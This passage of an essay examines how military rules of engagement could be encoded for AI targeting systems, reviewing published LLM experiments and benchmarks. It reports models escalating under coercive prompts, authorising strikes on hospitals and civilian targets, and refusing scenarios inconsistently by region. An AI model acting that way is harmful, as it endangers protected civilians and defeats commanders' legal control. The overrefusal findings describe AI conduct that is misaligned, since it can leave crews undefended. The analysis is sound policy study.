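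#### Reasoning about the whole situation

People rarely apply one rule alone. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", and lawyers generally read this as a ban on assassination in wartime, which few readers would guess from the text. Schieman's other example is from counterinsurgency, where ROE have often let soldiers fire on unmarked civilian vehicles that seemed to be giving medical care, partly because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. The Geneva Convention protects vehicles marked with a red cross or red crescent, so firing on unmarked ones was legally defensible, but it fits badly with the Convention's purpose of helping the wounded.

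Numbering the rules does little to solve this problem, and less than it does for Schieman's other two difficulties, because a list of measures mostly leaves out how they relate to one another. A program could look for a red cross on a vehicle, find none and permit the attack, while a soldier who saw men lifting a casualty into the vehicle might hold fire, perhaps remembering the separate rule against attacking people who are out of the fight.

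#### Obeying the law without having rules

One reply is that commanders may only need a machine that behaves lawfully, whether or not it contains any rules. Schieman has some sympathy with this reply but worries that a system trained on examples of lawful attacks might learn only something close to "do not target civilians", with exceptions that nobody could see. Schieman also objects that such systems struggled with situations unlike their training data. AI systems have become much better at unfamiliar tasks since Schieman was writing, soon after ChatGPT appeared, so hidden exceptions are now the more serious worry.

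A profile offers a partial answer, because a programmer can constrain a trained system with an explicit ban on attacking civilians. But if another trained system decides who is a civilian, the ban covers only the people that system labels as civilians, so its identification errors again create hidden exceptions.

### Legislation and training

In *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (1994), the US Army lawyer Martins argued that the Army and Marine Corps relied too much on a "legislative" model, which treats ROE as a body of law for soldiers to interpret and the authorities to enforce. Soldiers under stress, he argued, cannot reason through such a text. Once the shooting starts, they follow principles that "repetitive or potent experiences have etched into their minds".

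Martins describes two ways rules of engagement (ROE) can go wrong. In Beirut in 1983, marine sentries with contradictory ROE hesitated as a truck bomb approached, and the attack killed 241 marines and sailors. In Somalia in 1993, an American soldier killed an unarmed civilian who was running away, and later claimed to have been firing a warning shot that the ROE allowed.

Martins proposed a set of standing rules that soldiers would learn in advance, training scenarios to reinforce them, and a standard format for adding rules for a particular operation. Written rules would remain, but soldiers would rely mainly on their training.

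#### The counterpart for machines

Panic and forgetfulness do not affect an ordinary program, and it can check 30 rules as reliably as three. The legislative model therefore suits hand-coded systems such as the ethical governor, as long as the rules are clear. The closest equivalent to training is running test scenarios to find where the code gives a result its drafters did not want.

A language model is more like Martins's soldier, because much of its behaviour comes from training and a written profile only adds to its prompt. Developers could train it further on ROE scenarios with answers that military lawyers had approved. They could hardly retrain it every time a commander changed a measure, so the rules for one operation would still have to be supplied as text, much as under Martins's scheme.

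Prompts can strongly affect how these models behave. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes wargames in which models made decisions for nations. Prompting the models to reflect on de-escalation reduced violent escalation by more than 80 per cent, as did making their output less random.

But other text can push the models the opposite way. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that a coercive framing made eight models escalate in 28.6 per cent of rounds, up from 10.7 per cent. A legal framing brought the share back down to 10.9 per cent. An urgently worded message from headquarters might therefore change how a model applies a profile, even if the measures stayed the same.

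Soldiers train in units, with their officers and equipment. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly argues that armed forces need to evaluate an AI model for targeting together with its data, operators, command structure and pace of work. A model that did well when tested alone might still fail if a tired operator approved everything it suggested.

### Language models at a simulated checkpoint

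Few published experiments give a language model a numbered set of ROE. The closest is by Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*. Their simulated checkpoint has four gates, guarded by drones and ground robots, and 30 rules: ten ROE, ten on workflow and ten on what each kind of machine may do. The system works in five steps:

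1. A message arrives, such as "An unknown vehicle is approaching the west gate."
2. A search program picks the three rules whose wording best matches the message.
3. A language model receives the message, those rules and the machines' positions, and returns commands in a fixed format.
4. The same model, with a different prompt, judges whether the commands comply with the rules.
5. The machines carry out the approved commands, and the judge checks the result.

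Solanki and colleagues gave ten messages to each of four models small enough to run on a desktop computer. Gemma-2B passed all ten and took 4.17 seconds on average. LLaMA-3.1-8B passed 80 per cent according to the judge, but 70 per cent under a stricter check of every rule and required action. Qwen-2.5-7B failed every message in three of the five categories.

Ten messages make a small test. If a model handled each message correctly 75 per cent of the time, it would still pass all ten with a probability of

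0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056,

or about one time in 18. The judge also provides limited protection, because it is the same model and may make the same mistakes. Solanki and colleagues note that its verdict could count a mission as acceptable even if it left some gates uncovered, which breaks one of the workflow rules.

#### Rules the model never receives

The search for matching rules can leave out the most important one. Part of each rule's score is its Jaccard similarity to the message, which is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in the two together:

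J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

ROE-01, the ban on violent force without sensor evidence of hostile intent, shares only the word "is" with the message about the west gate, for a similarity of 1/22, or about 0.05. The workflow for unknown vehicles shares two words with the message, for a similarity of 2/17, or about 0.12. The search also uses a second, looser comparison of the wording, but in the published example ROE-01 was not among the three rules sent to the model. Because there are so few rules, the simplest fix is to send the model all of them.

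The published example also shows that a rule can lose its meaning in a summary as well as in code. ROE-07 in the full list forbids entering restricted zones unless there is a verified threat, but the sample prompt gives it as "Protect restricted zone access points", which is a duty to guard the entrances. Solanki and colleagues call the prompt simplified, so the models may have received the full wording.

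### Larger tests of rules and law

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about US military law, ethics and ROE, taking the ROE from a Marine Corps training text. Average scores ranged from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, and no model refused more than nine questions.

The published questions have three options, so guessing helps. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

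k + (1 − k)/3.

On that assumption, a score of 81.1 per cent means the model answered about 72 per cent of the questions without guessing, and a score of 95.4 per cent means it answered about 93 per cent without guessing.

A high score on these questions may not carry over to a NATO profile. In one question, the correct answer is that force in self-defence may exceed the means and intensity of the hostile act. A model that applied this US rule to a measure permitting only "minimum force" could allow too much force. A patrol also has to notice which issue matters, which is already given in the questions.

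*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether models notice legal problems. It asked nine models for a course of action in 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945. The scenarios test the law of armed conflict, not rules of engagement.

| Model | Legal compliance (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0 | 10.3 |
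| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0 | 2.9 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 75.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0 | 1.5 |

Small models like the three at the bottom could run aboard a vessel with no radio link. These three often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects such places. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B to save memory, its compliance fell to 7.5 per cent, and it still took about 17 seconds on a gaming laptop to reach a decision. Across all the models, most violations seemed to come from failing to recognise that a legal limit applied.

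The refusals and violations resemble Martins's two dangers, hesitation and excessive force, but the refusals did not track the law closely. All three commercial models refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the post-Soviet region, which were just as violent.

Three language models marked the answers using checklists from military lawyers. All three were also among the models tested, which may have raised their own scores. Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026. Developers have since released stronger models, so the best models would probably score higher now.

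Models may also refuse open requests for unlawful acts but still choose such acts while pursuing another goal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) cites an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts seeking violations of the law of war, and most refused more than 90 per cent of them. But in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, three models made targeting decisions in 90 simulated crises, and all three chose some civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90.

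Training a model to respect rules more strictly could also have a drawback. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd. A model with this tendency might also miss a justified exception to a measure.

### Reading the original text or translating it

*Think Before You Act* (2026) argues that language models can reason with an organisation's rules as written, without first turning them into code. For ROE, this would preserve a lot that a programmer might lose, since a model could read the notes and guidance along with each measure. It might detect the wrong rule number in the Sanremo Handbook's specimen ROEAUTH, or infer that permission for a non-compliant boarding covers a compliant one.

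But reading the text cannot reveal a decision the drafter never made. For example, the guard vessel's profile does not specify whether the civilian crew accompany the Force. In code, someone has to enter a value for this, and a blank is easy to see. A language model asked whether to defend the crew might answer yes or no, and so decide their status without authorisation.

The interpretation is also harder to inspect. *Think Before You Act* counts it as an advantage that a model can write out which rules it consulted and why it reached its decision. That would help an investigator, but the explanation is generated text and may not describe what produced the decision. The model also produces an explanation only when it decides a case, whereas a lawyer can review a program's conditions before the vessel sails.

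Errors follow a different pattern as well. If a model applies a rule correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 20 decisions in a row right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

A mistake in ordinary code gives the same wrong result every time the same conditions occur. This repetition makes the mistake worse until someone notices the wrong results, but then makes it easier to find and correct.

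A language model could instead translate the profile into code once, for people to check. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that the model may omit a clause or add a rule that the text does not support. In *AgentSpec* (2025), rules that a model wrote for a self-driving car prevented law-breaking in five of eight scenarios, but they also made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. Meaning was clearly lost in that translation, but an engineer can see the five-metre limit in the code and change it.

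*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) proposes keeping orders in both written and coded form. A planner writes an order in the usual military format and pairs its paragraphs with coded rules. Each rule specifies a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. An officer then approves the plan as a whole. A lawyer could compare each paragraph with its code, but the pairing does not prove that they match.

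The proposal's invented example is a rescue drone that loses radio contact in the mountains. Four rules run on a chip inside the drone and block forbidden manoeuvres even without a link. Two more run on a remote system that checks the drone's records against them after it reconnects, so they can reveal a breach that happened out of contact but not prevent it. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

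A language model could provide a second check in this design. Before approval, it could flag paragraphs that did not seem to match their code. During a mission, it could stop an action that the code allowed but the text seemed to forbid. This would only narrow the permissions, which a subordinate commander may also do. The drafter would have to authorise the model to stop actions taken in self-defence, since a model that refused too readily could leave a crew undefended.
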